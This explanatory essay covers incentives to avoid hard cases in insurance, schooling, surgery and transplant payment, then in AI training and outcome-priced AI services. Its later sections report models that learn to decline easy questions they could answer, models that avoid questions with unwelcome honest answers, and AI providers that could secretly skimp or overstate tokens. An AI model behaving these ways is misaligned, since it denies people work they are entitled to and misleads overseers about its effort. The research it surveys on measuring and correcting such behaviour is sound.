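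| | Payment with the diagnosis | Payment without it | Average payment for a sick person | Average payment for a healthy person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-cost formula | $9,200 | $2,800 | $8,560 | $3,440 |
| Overpaying for the diagnosis | $11,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 |

Under the average-cost formula, the insurer loses $1,440 on the average sick person, because it receives only $2,800 for those who lack the diagnosis. It therefore gains by giving sick people poor service. The second formula costs the payer the same in total but removes that gain.

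It assumes that the insurer influences who joins only through the quality of its services. An insurer that can aim its advertising at people with the diagnosis will do so, because they now bring in $1,800 more than they cost on average. The second formula also raises the reward for adding a diagnosis to someone's record from $6,400 to $10,000. This is a serious drawback because Medicare Advantage insurers already add so many diagnoses.

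Reinsurance pays part of a member's actual bill. If the payer covers 80% of each member's costs above $50,000, a member with $150,000 of bills costs the insurer $70,000. The insurer loses less on very sick members, but it also saves only 20 cents of each dollar it cuts from their care above $50,000. Someone who reliably costs $30,000 a year never reaches $50,000, so the insurer has as much reason to avoid them as before. The exchange insurers that Geruso and colleagues studied received both risk adjustment and reinsurance, and still had reason to avoid patients with multiple sclerosis.

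### Ranking pupils who started level

A pass mark made some pupils worth more to schools than others. In *Pay for Percentile* (2012), Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal proposed comparing each pupil with pupils elsewhere who had the same score at the start of the year. At the end of the year, the school authority would rank the pupils in each comparison group, and a teacher's bonus would depend on the average rank of that teacher's pupils.

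In the earlier example, the pass rate favoured tutoring Ben, who was just below the pass mark, over Ana, who would learn twice as much. Suppose tutoring would move Ana from ahead of 40% of the pupils who started level with her to ahead of 70%, but Ben only from 50% to 65%. A teacher paid by these rankings would do better by tutoring Ana. The authority needs only the order of the scores, so it can also change the questions every year, which makes drilling pupils on old papers less useful.

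Pupils with the same starting score can still differ in ways the teacher sees. The teacher has a reason to favour a pupil who missed a term through illness and will catch up quickly over one with a severe learning difficulty. A school may also keep a weak pupil away from the final test, unless the authority gives absent pupils a low rank. Teachers whose pupils are in the same comparison groups have less reason to share good lessons, since one teacher's gain is another's loss.

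In a randomised trial in Tanzania, Isaac Mbiti, Mauricio Romero and Youdi Schipper compared this scheme with a simpler one that paid teachers for each of several skill levels their pupils reached. Both schemes raised the scores of weak and strong pupils alike. Several pass marks spread over the range of skill may therefore achieve much of what a ranking does, and teachers can understand them more easily.

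### Smaller bonuses

A principal can also reduce how much the agent gains or loses from the result. The hospital in the earlier example received 10 per patient, so it made 6 on a mild patient and 1 on a severe one, and lost 3 on a very severe one. If the payer instead gives it 5 per patient plus half the cost of treatment, it makes 3 on the mild patient and 0.5 on the severe one, and loses 1.5 on the very severe one. This halves the hospital's incentive to dump the very severe patient, but also its incentive to avoid waste. Ellis and McGuire recommended a mixture of this kind in 1986.

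The Work Programme, by contrast, tied more of contractors' pay to results. Under the programme it replaced, about 40% of a contractor's possible payment for each client was due when the client joined, 30% when they started a job and 30% when they kept it. In the Work Programme, according to Rees and colleagues, the split was closer to 10%, 25% and 65%. Yet 27% of jobseekers over 25 who completed the Work Programme found lasting work, compared with an adjusted 26% under the earlier scheme. The economy and other parts of the design also differed, but these figures show no sign that relying so heavily on results achieved much.

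A contractor can collect a large joining fee and then do very little. Carter and Whitworth discuss also paying for steps towards work, which would reward progress that falls short of a job. But if a contractor earns enough from those steps, it may send clients on course after course without finding them work.

### Duties to accept and random assignment

Some rules forbid most refusals. Under the "cab-rank rule", a barrister in England and Wales must take a case in their field if they are available and the client offers a proper fee, whatever they think of the client. A 1986 American law requires hospitals that take part in Medicare and have emergency departments to examine anyone who arrives and stabilise those with an emergency condition, even if they cannot pay.

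Both duties have gaps. A barrister can refuse a case by claiming to be too busy or too inexperienced, and outsiders will struggle to check. The hospital's duty covers the emergency but not the months of treatment that might prevent the next one, and the law provides no money for treating uninsured patients.

The Work Programme assigned each person at random to one of the two or three main contractors in their area, so contractors couldn't choose their clients. They could still choose how much to help each one. Like the driving instructor with one spare hour, an adviser who can't refuse anyone gains most by giving that hour to the client who is nearly ready. A ban on refusals can even leave a hard client worse off, if the client would otherwise have found a specialist who wanted the case.

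The government tried to prevent this with minimum standards of service, but it let contractors write their own, and officials couldn't effectively monitor the 212 standards that resulted. Random assignment makes contractors easier to compare, because with enough clients their caseloads will be about equally hard. The government used the comparison to move 5% of new referrals in each area to the better performers. Foster and colleagues report that officials noticed no effect on results, and that many contractors thought the shift was too small to matter.

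### New York's exclusion of patients in shock

When agents avoid hard cases to protect their reputations, a principal can leave the riskiest cases out of the published score. In cardiogenic shock, the heart can't pump enough blood to the body. Zimmet, in *The Double-edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting*, gives a death rate of more than 40% when patients in shock have stenting, compared with about 0.6% for planned procedures. One patient in shock therefore adds more expected deaths than 65 planned procedures. New York began leaving patients in shock out of its published death rates as a trial in 2006 and made the exclusion permanent in 2008. In 2010 it also began excluding some patients who were in a coma after a cardiac arrest, according to Strom, McCabe and colleagues (2017), in *Management of Patients with Cardiac Arrest Complicating Myocardial Infarction in New York*.

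A study led by James McCabe followed heart-attack patients in shock from 2002 to 2012. In New York, the share who had stenting or a similar procedure (PCI) rose from 30.5% before the change in public reporting to 39.7% afterwards, and the share who died in hospital fell from 47.1% to 35.5%. Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016) reports that, after adjustment for differences between patients, the chance of having PCI rose by 28% in New York and 9% in four other states. The adjusted risk of death fell by 24% in New York and 9% in the other states.

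The extra procedures can't explain the whole fall in deaths. About nine more patients in every hundred had stenting and nearly twelve fewer died, so each extra procedure would have had to save more than one life. Changes in diagnosis may explain part of the fall. Once patients recorded as being in shock were left out of the figures, cardiologists had more reason to record shock in milder cases, especially in patients they were about to treat. That would raise the treatment rate and lower the death rate among patients recorded as being in shock, even if nobody's care changed. Zimmet notes that New York doctors began to use a heart-pressure test more often on patients in shock, and that this test is one way to qualify a patient for the exclusion.

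*Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York* (Bangalore, Guo and colleagues, 2016) compared similar patients in New York and Michigan, which doesn't publish cardiologists' results. The share who had stenting rose from 31.1% to 40.7% in New York and from 41.2% to 57.8% in Michigan. The gap between the states grew from 10 to 17 percentage points, so this comparison shows no benefit from the exclusion. However, it included only 2,126 patients, while McCabe's study had 11,298 from New York alone. The exclusion may well have led cardiologists to treat more people in shock, but how many more is unclear.

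Bangalore thought New York still lagged in invasive treatment because of its strict definition of cardiogenic shock. Healio's *Rates of invasive treatment for cardiogenic shock lag in NY* (2016) explains that a cardiologist has to prove the patient was in shock before the procedure began. If there is no time to do that and the patient dies, the death counts against the cardiologist.

Excluding different groups of patients makes little difference to most cardiologists' ratings. Healio's *PCI mortality rates unaffected by inclusion of patients with cardiogenic shock* (2017) describes a study that recalculated New York's death rates under different exclusion rules. Cardiologists' rates under the current and alternative rules were almost perfectly correlated. But individual cardiologists still have reason to worry, because 10% to 15% of those who stood out as unusually good or bad under one rule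 didn't under another. In an accompanying editorial, Resnic and Majithia proposed leaving all patients in shock out of the public reports while continuing to review every case privately. Without that review, poor treatment of the excluded patients could go unnoticed.

### Paying kidney hospitals for access

New York removed a penalty for treating hard cases but added no reward. Medicare's six-year Increasing Organ Transplant Access model, which began in July 2025, pays hospitals for providing more kidney transplants. According to CMS's *Increasing Organ Transplant Access (IOTA) Model Frequently Asked Questions*, it is compulsory for eligible hospitals in half of the country's organ donation areas. Hospitals in the other half serve as a comparison group, which the 2007 survival rule lacked.

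Each hospital gets a score out of 100. The score depends on how many transplants it does compared with a target based on its own past, how often it accepts the organs it is offered, and how many of its transplanted kidneys keep working. Above 60 points, Medicare pays the hospital a bonus for each Medicare patient's transplant:

bonus = $15,000 × (score − 60) / 40

A score of 80 earns a hospital $7,500 per transplant, or $375,000 if it does 50 such transplants. From the second year, a hospital that scores below 40 owes Medicare $2,000 × (40 − score) / 40 per transplant, so a score of 20 costs $1,000 per transplant. Each extra point is worth $375 per transplant when the score is above 60 and $50 when it is below 40. Scores from 40 to 60 bring neither a bonus nor a penalty, so a hospital that could improve from 45 to 55, but no further, has no financial reason to try.

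In the first year, the measure of working kidneys did not adjust for patient or organ risk. A hospital that accepted a doubtful kidney for a frail patient could gain points for the transplant but lose points if the kidney failed. In June, CMS (2026) published a rule that added risk adjustment from July 2026. Hospitals can now earn up to 20 points based on their rank on this measure, according to CMS's *Increasing Organ Transplant Access Performance Year 2 Model Update*. A hospital that drops from the 60th percentile to the 40th loses three points, or $1,125 per transplant if its total score stays above 60.

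The June rule also extended the bonuses and penalties, which had depended only on transplants for people in traditional Medicare, to include transplants for those in Medicare Advantage. CMS considered cutting the maximum bonus to $10,000 but kept it at $15,000. It raised the threshold for exemption from 11 adult transplants a year to 15, which spares some of the hospitals whose results depend most on luck. When a Medicare patient can no longer receive organ offers, the hospital must also tell them within ten days and explain why, which makes it harder to set a patient aside without their knowledge.

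IOTA counts a transplant from a healthy brother to a fit 40-year-old the same as a transplant of a doubtful kidney to a frail 70-year-old. A hospital can therefore raise its numbers with easy patients first, and has a reason to take harder ones only when it can do more transplants than the easy patients need. Results from the first year, which ended on 30 June 2026, can show only how hospitals responded to bonuses, because the penalties and the risk adjustment came later.

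### Combining the remedies

A principal can combine several of these remedies. For example, random assignment stops a contractor from choosing its clients, and a price that matches each client's difficulty gives it a reason to help the ones it gets. The Work Programme assigned clients at random but did not match its prices to each client's difficulty.

| Remedy | What it stops | What it leaves open |
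|---|---|---|
| Higher prices for harder groups | Preferring an easy group, if the prices allow for success rates | Preferring the easiest people within each group |
| Overpaying for signs of illness | Poor service aimed at driving sick people away | Adding diagnoses, and seeking out people who have them |
| Reinsurance | Avoiding people because of a few enormous bills | Avoiding people with steady, moderately high costs |
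| Ranking pupils who started level | Concentrating on pupils near a pass mark | Favouring pupils who will catch up fastest |
| Mixing fixed and outcome pay | Part of the gain from choosing easy cases | Taking the fixed fee and doing little |
| A duty to accept | Open refusal | Excuses, and skimping after acceptance |
| Random assignment | Choosing clients | Skimping |
| Leaving the riskiest cases out of the score | Refusing those cases to protect a rating | Refusing cases that just miss the definition, and poor care nobody reviews |
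| Paying for access | Keeping numbers low to protect a success rate | Filling the extra places with easy cases |

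## How AI models learn to decline hard tasks

Developers often train AI models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and a program or another model scores each attempt. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This changes the model's behavior whether or not the model wants a high score. If "I don't know" is a possible response, its score affects how often the model abstains, meaning that it declines a task instead of attempting it.

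### The cutoff for abstaining

Let p be the model's chance of answering correctly. Abstaining earns more on average when

reward for abstaining > p × reward for a correct answer + (1 − p) × reward for a wrong answer

In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) derive a rule for when a model should give up partway through a problem, which compares the expected reward for continuing with the reward for abstaining. Suppose a correct answer scores +1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1. A model whose answer has probability p of being correct then has an expected score of 2p − 1 if it answers, so it should abstain when p is below 0.5, as Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *TIAR*. If a wrong answer scores −9 instead, the cutoff rises to 0.9.

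Many tests give both abstentions and wrong answers a score of zero, so guessing raises a model's expected score however small its chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that this kind of scoring leads language models to guess confidently, and they proposed penalising errors, according to *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026).

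Just telling a model that wrong answers will be penalized seems to do little to make it abstain. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models that the penalty for a wrong answer would be up to 100 times the reward for a correct one, and allowed them to abstain. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, although they got more than 10% of the answers wrong. Newer models may respond better, but the result explains why researchers have tried to teach abstention in training.

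### A small change in the reward

A model's coverage is the share of tasks it attempts. If models followed the cutoff exactly, a developer could control coverage by changing the reward for abstaining.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, varied the reward for abstaining when training a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on three sets of factual questions. A correct answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1. When abstaining also earned −1, the model answered nearly everything. Raising the abstention reward to −0.9 should have made the model decline only questions it had less than a 5% chance of answering correctly, but the share of questions it answered fell abruptly. Raising the reward further made little difference.

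| Reward for abstaining | Cutoff | Coverage, Natural Questions | Coverage, PopQA | Coverage, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | p = 0.25 | 51.7% | 19.5% | 73.9% |
| 0 | p = 0.50 | 50.6% | 19.7% | 72.7% |
| +0.5 | p = 0.75 | 47.0% | 23.2% | 72.7% |

On PopQA, which asks about many obscure subjects, the model answered slightly more questions when the reward for abstaining was higher. Some of the original fall in coverage may have been appropriate, since a small model has almost no chance of answering many of these questions correctly. Coverage could also stay flat if the model had a moderate chance of success on only a few questions.

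Neither explanation accounts for the results in *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a model trained to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When abstaining also earned 0, the model answered 49.3% of the questions correctly and declined 1.7%. When abstaining earned 0.05, the model declined 99.9% and got none right, although that reward again favors abstaining only when the chance of being right is below 5%.

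The collapse depended on what the model had learned beforehand. Another copy of the model first learned from 5,000 worked examples by a stronger model. After training with an abstention reward of 0.2, this copy declined only 23.9% of the questions and got 48.8% right.

### How early abstention becomes permanent

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to how a common training method compares responses. The model gives several responses to the same question. Each response's training score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and responses with positive scores become more likely. Early in training, when a group contains any abstentions, the other responses are usually all wrong. In such a group, the reward for abstaining is always above the average.

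Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the difference between a tiny advantage and a large one. Suppose a group has four wrong answers at −1 and one abstention at −0.9. The average is −0.98 and the standard deviation is 0.04, so the abstention's training score is 0.08 / 0.04 = 2. If abstaining earns 0 instead, the average is −0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, and the score is again 2. This may be why raising the reward for abstaining from −1 to −0.9 mattered so much more than the later increases.

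When abstaining earns −0.9, one correct answer among the four attempts would make the abstention's score negative. But a model with a 20% chance of answering correctly will fail all four attempts 41% of the time. Averaged over every possible result of the four attempts, this reward makes the model more likely to abstain whenever its chance of answering correctly is below about 30%, although the intended cutoff is 5%.

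As the model abstains more often, the developer's choice of rewards matters even less. With four abstentions and one attempt, the attempt scores +2 if it is right and −2 if it is wrong, whatever the original penalty, so the cutoff is 0.5. Che and colleagues derive the same limit for larger groups and point out that it also undermines severe penalties. A developer might penalise errors enough to set a cutoff of 0.82 and still get a model that learns to answer when its chance of being right is 0.6.

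If the model abstains in every response in a group, the responses all earn the same reward and score zero, so the model learns nothing from them. With the smallest training batch size Gao and colleagues tried, a model quickly reached 100% abstention and stopped learning.

Che and colleagues found that a model could also collapse into not answering under a method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They trained a small model on a mixture of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering, measured across 500 questions from the easier set, fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008. When the researchers made it answer those questions, it was right 94% to 97% of the time.

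Training on hard questions had led the model to decline easy ones too. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions and left the rest of the training unchanged, the model kept answering the easy ones. Much the same internal parameters controlled whether it answered either kind, so penalties for errors on hard questions made it less likely to answer any question.

Training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but this penalty does little to pull a model back once it has almost stopped answering. The pull from the penalty and the pull from the rewards both shrink in proportion to a(1 − a), where a is the probability of answering. That product falls from 0.25 when a is 0.5 to about 0.001 when a is 0.001. In one run with a larger model, coverage collapsed by step 10 and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps, so a collapse can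 last a very long time without being permanent.

A model that has collapsed declines easy questions as well as hard ones, unlike a surgeon who avoids only the hard cases. It gets less reward than it would by answering the easy questions, so the collapse is a failure of training rather than a sensible response to the reward.

A fixed reward doesn't always lead to collapse. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on logic puzzles with the +1, 0 and −1 rewards. It declined about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, and its error rate fell from 15% to below 2%. When the penalty for each error was 10, the model declined 97% of the easier puzzles early in training, but this later fell back to 10%. It declined everything only when the penalty was 20. Their training method doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which may be why the model's behaviour varied so much with the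 penalty, though the tasks and models also differed from those in the other studies.

### Rewards that depend on difficulty

Gao and colleagues propose rewarding abstention only when the model seems unable to answer. Abstaining earns +1 if none of the model's responses to a question is correct, and −1, the same as an error, if at least one is. In the first stage of training, half the questions use a simpler rule that gives zero for both errors and abstentions, so that on those questions, groups of responses without a correct answer can't push the model towards abstaining. The second stage uses the new reward for every question.

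They compared the methods on Natural Questions, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Training | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Fixed +1, 0 and −1 rewards | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL's two stages | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

The fixed rewards produce fewer correct answers than rewarding correct answers alone, and KARL recovers about a third of that loss. KARL does best if an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, but the fixed rewards do better if an error does more than 1.5 times as much harm.

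The mixture in the first stage matters too. When Gao and colleagues used the simpler rule for all the questions in that stage, the model stopped abstaining, and the second stage couldn't reverse this because there were no abstentions to reward. A weakness of the method is that one lucky guess makes abstaining count as an error.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues instead use an earlier version of the model to estimate p, the chance of answering correctly, for each question. They set the basic reward for abstaining at 1 − p^γ, where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. Abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering when p is below 0.5 if γ = 1, but only when p is below about 0.25 if γ = 0.2. They also lower the reward when the model abstains on more questions in a batch than these estimates predict, and raise it when the model abstains on fewer.

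Without the worked examples, the same kind of model that had declined 99.9% of questions now declined 24.6% and got 45.9% right. With the examples, accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while the share of all questions it got right fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%. Models often know less about minority cultures and less widely spoken languages, so rewarding abstention more where p is low could lead them to more often refuse people who ask about these subjects, and an average can hide this.

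Pan and colleagues also make abstention more attractive on hard questions. They estimate p, the model's chance of answering a question correctly, from its attempts at that question. They then add 1 − 2p to the training score for abstaining, after the attempts have been compared with each other. In single training runs, abstention was better than with the fixed rewards on 17 of 31 sets of questions, which is about what chance would produce, and accuracy was almost the same. The adjustment also raises the score for abstaining most when every attempt fails, which is the situation that Gao and colleagues blame for the collapse.

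### Answering first and deciding later

Another approach is to make the model answer every question in training and decide afterwards which answers to show. Che and colleagues had the model give each answer a confidence between 0 and 1, and rewarded it for correct answers and accurate confidence. The user then sees only answers with confidence above a chosen threshold.

Rewarding a model only for accurate confidence would be a mistake, because it can encourage wrong answers. Suppose the score is 1 minus the squared difference between the model's confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model that has a 40% chance of being right and reports 40% scores 0.76 on average. It could score a perfect 1 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0%. Che and colleagues show that a large enough reward for correctness removes this incentive.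 In their small model, coverage then rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. However, they read the model's confidence from its internal state and didn't test whether it could state that confidence in words.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues split the work further by training a model only to answer correctly and using a separate estimator to withhold doubtful answers. A developer can change the system's coverage, the share of questions it answers, without retraining it. At the same coverage, its error rate averaged 1.5 percentage points lower than that of models trained with fixed abstention rewards, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The advantage came from one reasoning model. On the other two models, its error rate was slightly higher on average.

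A separate estimator may not work well on questions from a new source. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained one on TriviaQA. On TriviaQA questions, it had 30.9% coverage and a 14.5% error rate, compared with 20.2% and 23.0% for a filter based on the original model's confidence. On questions from another source, it did better than the filter but worse than declining every question.

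### What models choose when they have to choose

So far the models could abstain. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, examined which of two tasks models pick when they have to do one. They gave 20 models from ten providers a series of such choices. Each model had to start on the task it picked, so its choice had a consequence. (By "preference" they mean a tendency to choose something, and take no position on whether models have feelings.)

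In one experiment, models chose between a list of items and a list twice as long. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. When tedious and creative tasks required the same length of output, models generally picked the shorter list more often for the tedious ones. This difference was larger in more capable models.

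In another study, models chose which of two questions to answer, and they avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would probably find unwelcome. The estimated effect was 310 points on Elo, the scale used for chess ratings, which means a model would pick such a question only about 14% of the time, other things being equal. But models favoured questions from people who seemed distressed, so they weren't simply avoiding uncomfortable conversations.

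The study doesn't show what caused these choices. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues argue that developers had no obvious reason to train models to avoid tedious work. But the researchers had no versions of the models from before the later stages of training, so they couldn't tell when the tendencies appeared. A model might have learned from human writing to avoid alphabetising.

Rewards for correct answers could also produce something that looks like a dislike of tedium. If a model gets 99.5% of temperature conversions right, it has a 67% chance of converting 80 without a mistake, but a 45% chance of converting 160. If training rewarded only perfect lists, the longer list would be the harder case. Metaphors have no single correct answer, so the number requested would matter less. The larger gap among more capable models counts somewhat against this explanation, since they should make fewer mistakes.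 Researchers could test it by comparing a model's choices on tedious tasks where it never makes mistakes with its choices on tedious tasks where it sometimes does.

The avoidance of unwelcome answers also has several possible explanations. People may have given honest but unwelcome answers low ratings in training, or the questions may have differed in some other way. Models labeled the questions, and they disagreed somewhat about which labels applied. The experiment also does not show that a model would refuse such a question, or answer it dishonestly, if a user asked it directly.

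### Models that write their own training tasks

A model that writes its own training tasks has even more control over its case mix than one that can decline tasks. Suppose one copy of a model writes problems and another solves them. Rewarding the writer for the solver's success rate favours trivial problems like 2 + 2, while rewarding it for the solver's failure rate favours impossible ones.

One remedy is to reward the writer for problems of intermediate difficulty, for example with 4p(1 − p), where p is the solver's success rate. The reward is 1 for a problem the solver gets right half the time, but only 0.19 for one it gets right 95% or 5% of the time. Problems of intermediate difficulty are also the most useful for training methods that compare several attempts, because the solver learns nothing when all the attempts succeed or all fail. Eight attempts at a problem include both successes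 and failures 99% of the time when p = 0.5, compared with 8% when p = 0.99.

This resembles a school's attention to pupils near the pass mark, except that which problems are rewarded changes as the solver improves. Once the solver has mastered a kind of problem, the writer gets less reward for producing more like it, and problems that were too hard can become worth writing.

The reward can still go to problems that teach the solver nothing, such as a question about the result of an imaginary coin toss, which has a success rate of one half, or a problem with an ambiguous answer. The developer has to check that each problem has a correct answer that the solver could work out. Testing the solver on outside problems, which the writer can't change, would show whether it is improving at anything beyond the writer's problems.

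### Honest abstention and avoidance

When a model declines a task, the refusal is honest and justified if the model would probably have failed, and avoidance if it would probably have succeeded. The same distinction applies to surgeons, but a hospital can't find out how a patient would have fared with an operation that never happened. A developer can often run the declined task again and make the model attempt it. If the task could affect the outside world, the developer should run it in an isolated copy of the environment.

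This test can miss avoidance if the model makes little effort when forced to answer. It also doesn't suit questions with no good answer, such as those based on a false premise.

Accuracy on the tasks a model attempts is hard to interpret without coverage, the share of tasks it attempts. Davidov and colleagues raised one model's accuracy on olympiad mathematics from 16% to 64% by having it abandon 90% of the problems. Out of 1,000 problems, it would then get 64 right instead of 160. The 100 answers it still gives may be more useful if someone would otherwise have to check all 1,000, but a reader who saw only the accuracy would think the model had become four times as good.

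A model's overall coverage may not show which tasks it declines. Suppose two models each face 100 easy and 100 hard tasks, and the developer later makes them attempt the tasks they declined.

| | Attempted | Correct among those attempted | Correct when made to attempt the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, easy tasks | 100 of 100 | 95 | none declined |
| Model A, hard tasks | 20 of 100 | 10 | 8 of 80 |
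| Model B, easy tasks | 75 of 100 | 72 | 24 of 25 |
| Model B, hard tasks | 45 of 100 | 33 | 5 of 55 |

Both models attempt 60% of the tasks and get 87.5% of those right. Model A's abstentions are justified, because it would have failed 90% of the tasks it declined. Model B is much better at hard tasks, but it declines a quarter of the easy ones, nearly all of which it could have done.

Developers should therefore report coverage for each difficulty group alongside accuracy, as Mohamadi and colleagues did for their puzzles. Someone other than the developer should sort the tasks by difficulty before the test, using a measure the model can't influence, such as how long a skilled person takes to do them. Otherwise, a developer could label as hard whichever tasks the model declined. Reporting coverage by subject and language would also show whether a model declines some people's questions more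 often than others'.

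## AI services paid by the outcome

Some companies that sell AI services now charge by the result instead of by the user or by the amount of text the model produces. Intercom, a software company, does this with Fin, an AI agent that answers customers' questions for other businesses. If a shopper asks an online store where a parcel is and Fin's answer settles the matter, the store pays Intercom $0.99, but it usually pays nothing if an employee has to take over.

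### What counts as a resolved query

Intercom counts two kinds of resolution, according to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a page for its clients. In a confirmed resolution, the customer replies with something like "That helped". In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. According to Fin's pricing page, 24 hours of silence counts as an assumed resolution for businesses that use Fin with another company's helpdesk software.

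| What happens | Charge |
|---|---|
| The customer confirms that the answer helped | $0.99 |
| The customer leaves after an answer, satisfied or not | $0.99 |
| Fin follows a procedure that the business set up to end in a hand-off | $0.99 |
| Fin hands over under the business's general escalation rules | None |
| The customer asks for a person, or Fin detects frustration and hands over | None |
| Fin asks a question and the customer never replies | None |

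The third and fourth rows can describe very similar events. If a business wants a person to handle every refund above $500, it pays for each hand-off when that instruction is in its refund procedure, but pays nothing when the instruction is in its general rules. The charge in the third row is reasonable if Fin has already checked the order and collected the details, because that saves the employee some work.

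It is harder to tell whether a customer who leaves without replying was helped. Suppose a store gets 1,000 queries a month. Fin solves 600 of them and hands 300 to employees, and the other 100 customers get an answer that doesn't help and leave without saying so. Intercom bills the store $693 for 700 resolutions, including $99 for the customers who got no help. The resolution rate appears to be 70%, but only 60% of queries were solved by Fin. Intercom cancels the charge if a customer comes back to the same conversation for more help, but not if the customer phones instead or shops elsewhere.

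A business can be charged even when the customer asks for a person. According to Sher, if the business has set up Fin to collect information before a hand-off and the customer stops replying at that point, the conversation still counts as resolved.

### Who bears the hard queries

Under this contract Intercom has little reason to refuse a hard query. A surgeon's failed operation goes on a public record, and a contingency-fee lawyer who loses has wasted months of work. When an answer fails, Intercom loses only the cost of the computing. If an attempt cost 5 cents, it would be worth making whenever the chance of a billable result was above about 5%. Software can also hold many conversations at once, so answering a hard query doesn't keep it from answering an easy one.

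The greater risk is that Fin keeps trying when the customer needs a person. Intercom earns nothing if Fin hands a frustrated customer to an employee, but earns $0.99 if the customer gives up and leaves after an answer. There is no evidence that Intercom delays hand-offs for this reason, and Sher advises businesses to set rules that pass frustrated customers to an employee sooner. Intercom also has a reputation to protect, since a business that loses customers will eventually stop using Fin.

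The business pays its own employees to handle the queries that Fin can't resolve, which changes the mix of queries they see. Suppose they used to handle 600 easy queries that took 4 minutes each and 400 hard ones that took 14, an average of 8 minutes. If Fin takes all the easy ones, the average rises to 14 minutes even though nobody is working more slowly. So a manager who ranks employees by speed should compare them only on similar queries.

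Fin's pricing for sales work creates a different problem, because Intercom earns about ten times as much when Fin lets a doubtful prospect through. It charges $9.99 when Fin decides that a prospective buyer meets the business's criteria, for instance for a call with a salesperson, and $0.99 when Fin decides that the person doesn't. The business can check these decisions because it writes the criteria and can read each conversation it paid for.

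### Cheap answers to hard queries

A provider can also neglect hard queries without refusing them. Suppose it can answer with a model that costs 2 cents per query or a better one that costs 30 cents, and each resolution saves the business $6 in employee time.

| | Easy query | Hard query |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, cheap model | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of success, better model | 92% | 35% |
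| Provider's expected profit, cheap model | $0.87 | $0.08 |
| Provider's expected profit, better model | $0.61 | $0.05 |
| Expected saving for the business from using the better model | $0.12 | $1.50 |

The provider uses the cheap model for everything. This is efficient on easy queries, where the better model would cost 28 cents more and save the business only 12 cents, but it is skimping on hard queries, where the same 28 cents would save the business $1.50. The provider would use the better model for hard queries if each success on them paid more than $1.12. But then somebody would have to decide which queries are hard, and the provider would want to classify as many as possible that way.

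Research on contracts for AI services has mostly dealt with this sort of hidden cost-cutting. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) considers a provider that charges by the token, a short piece of text, and can secretly use a cheaper model and keep the difference. The paper proposes tying the provider's pay to an automated quality score. Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues show in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) that a provider paid by the token can also overstate the number of tokens, and they suggest charging by the character instead. Both papers cover only requests the provider has accepted, so they don't address a provider that improves its results by turning requests away.

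### Medicare's ACCESS model

Providers have more room to choose their cases in ACCESS, a ten-year Medicare experiment that began on July 5, 2026. It pays organisations that use technology to care for people with chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, joint or muscle pain, and depression. Some rely heavily on AI. Counsel Health (2026), which calls itself "AI-native", plans to start treating patients under ACCESS in early 2027, using its medical AI alongside its own physicians.

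Under CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications*, an organisation receives a fixed fee for each patient for a 12-month care period. Medicare pays up to half of it during the year and withholds the rest. If at least 50% of the patients who complete the year meet all their targets, the organisation gets the full fee for every patient. Below 50%, the fee shrinks in proportion, so a success rate of 40% earns 40/50, or 80%, of the full fee. The reduction cannot exceed half the full fee.

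Suppose an organisation could enrol 100 patients, of whom 60 have a 70% chance of meeting their targets and 40 have a 20% chance. If it enrols them all, it expects 42 + 8 = 50 successes, a rate of 50%. If it leaves out 20 of the harder patients, it expects 46 successes among 80 patients, a rate of 57.5%. Its chance of falling short of the 50% threshold drops from about 45% to about 5%.

But leaving out the harder patients also means losing their fees. Allowing for luck, the organisation expects the equivalent of about 96.5 full fees from the 100 patients and 79.8 from the 80. Each of the 20 harder patients adds about 0.84 of a fee on average, so the organisation gains by turning them away only if their care would cost more than that. A published death rate gives a surgeon no such reason to accept a risky patient.

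The financial value of a hard patient to an organisation depends on the organisation's success rate. When that rate is between 25% and 50%, total income is twice the fee multiplied by the number of successes, because the number of patients cancels out of the formula.

| Success rate among all patients | Value of one more patient with a 70% chance | Value of one more patient with a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
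| Safely above 50% | 1 fee | 1 fee |
| Between 25% and 50% | 1.4 fees | 0.4 of a fee |
| Below 25% | 0.5 of a fee | 0.5 of a fee |

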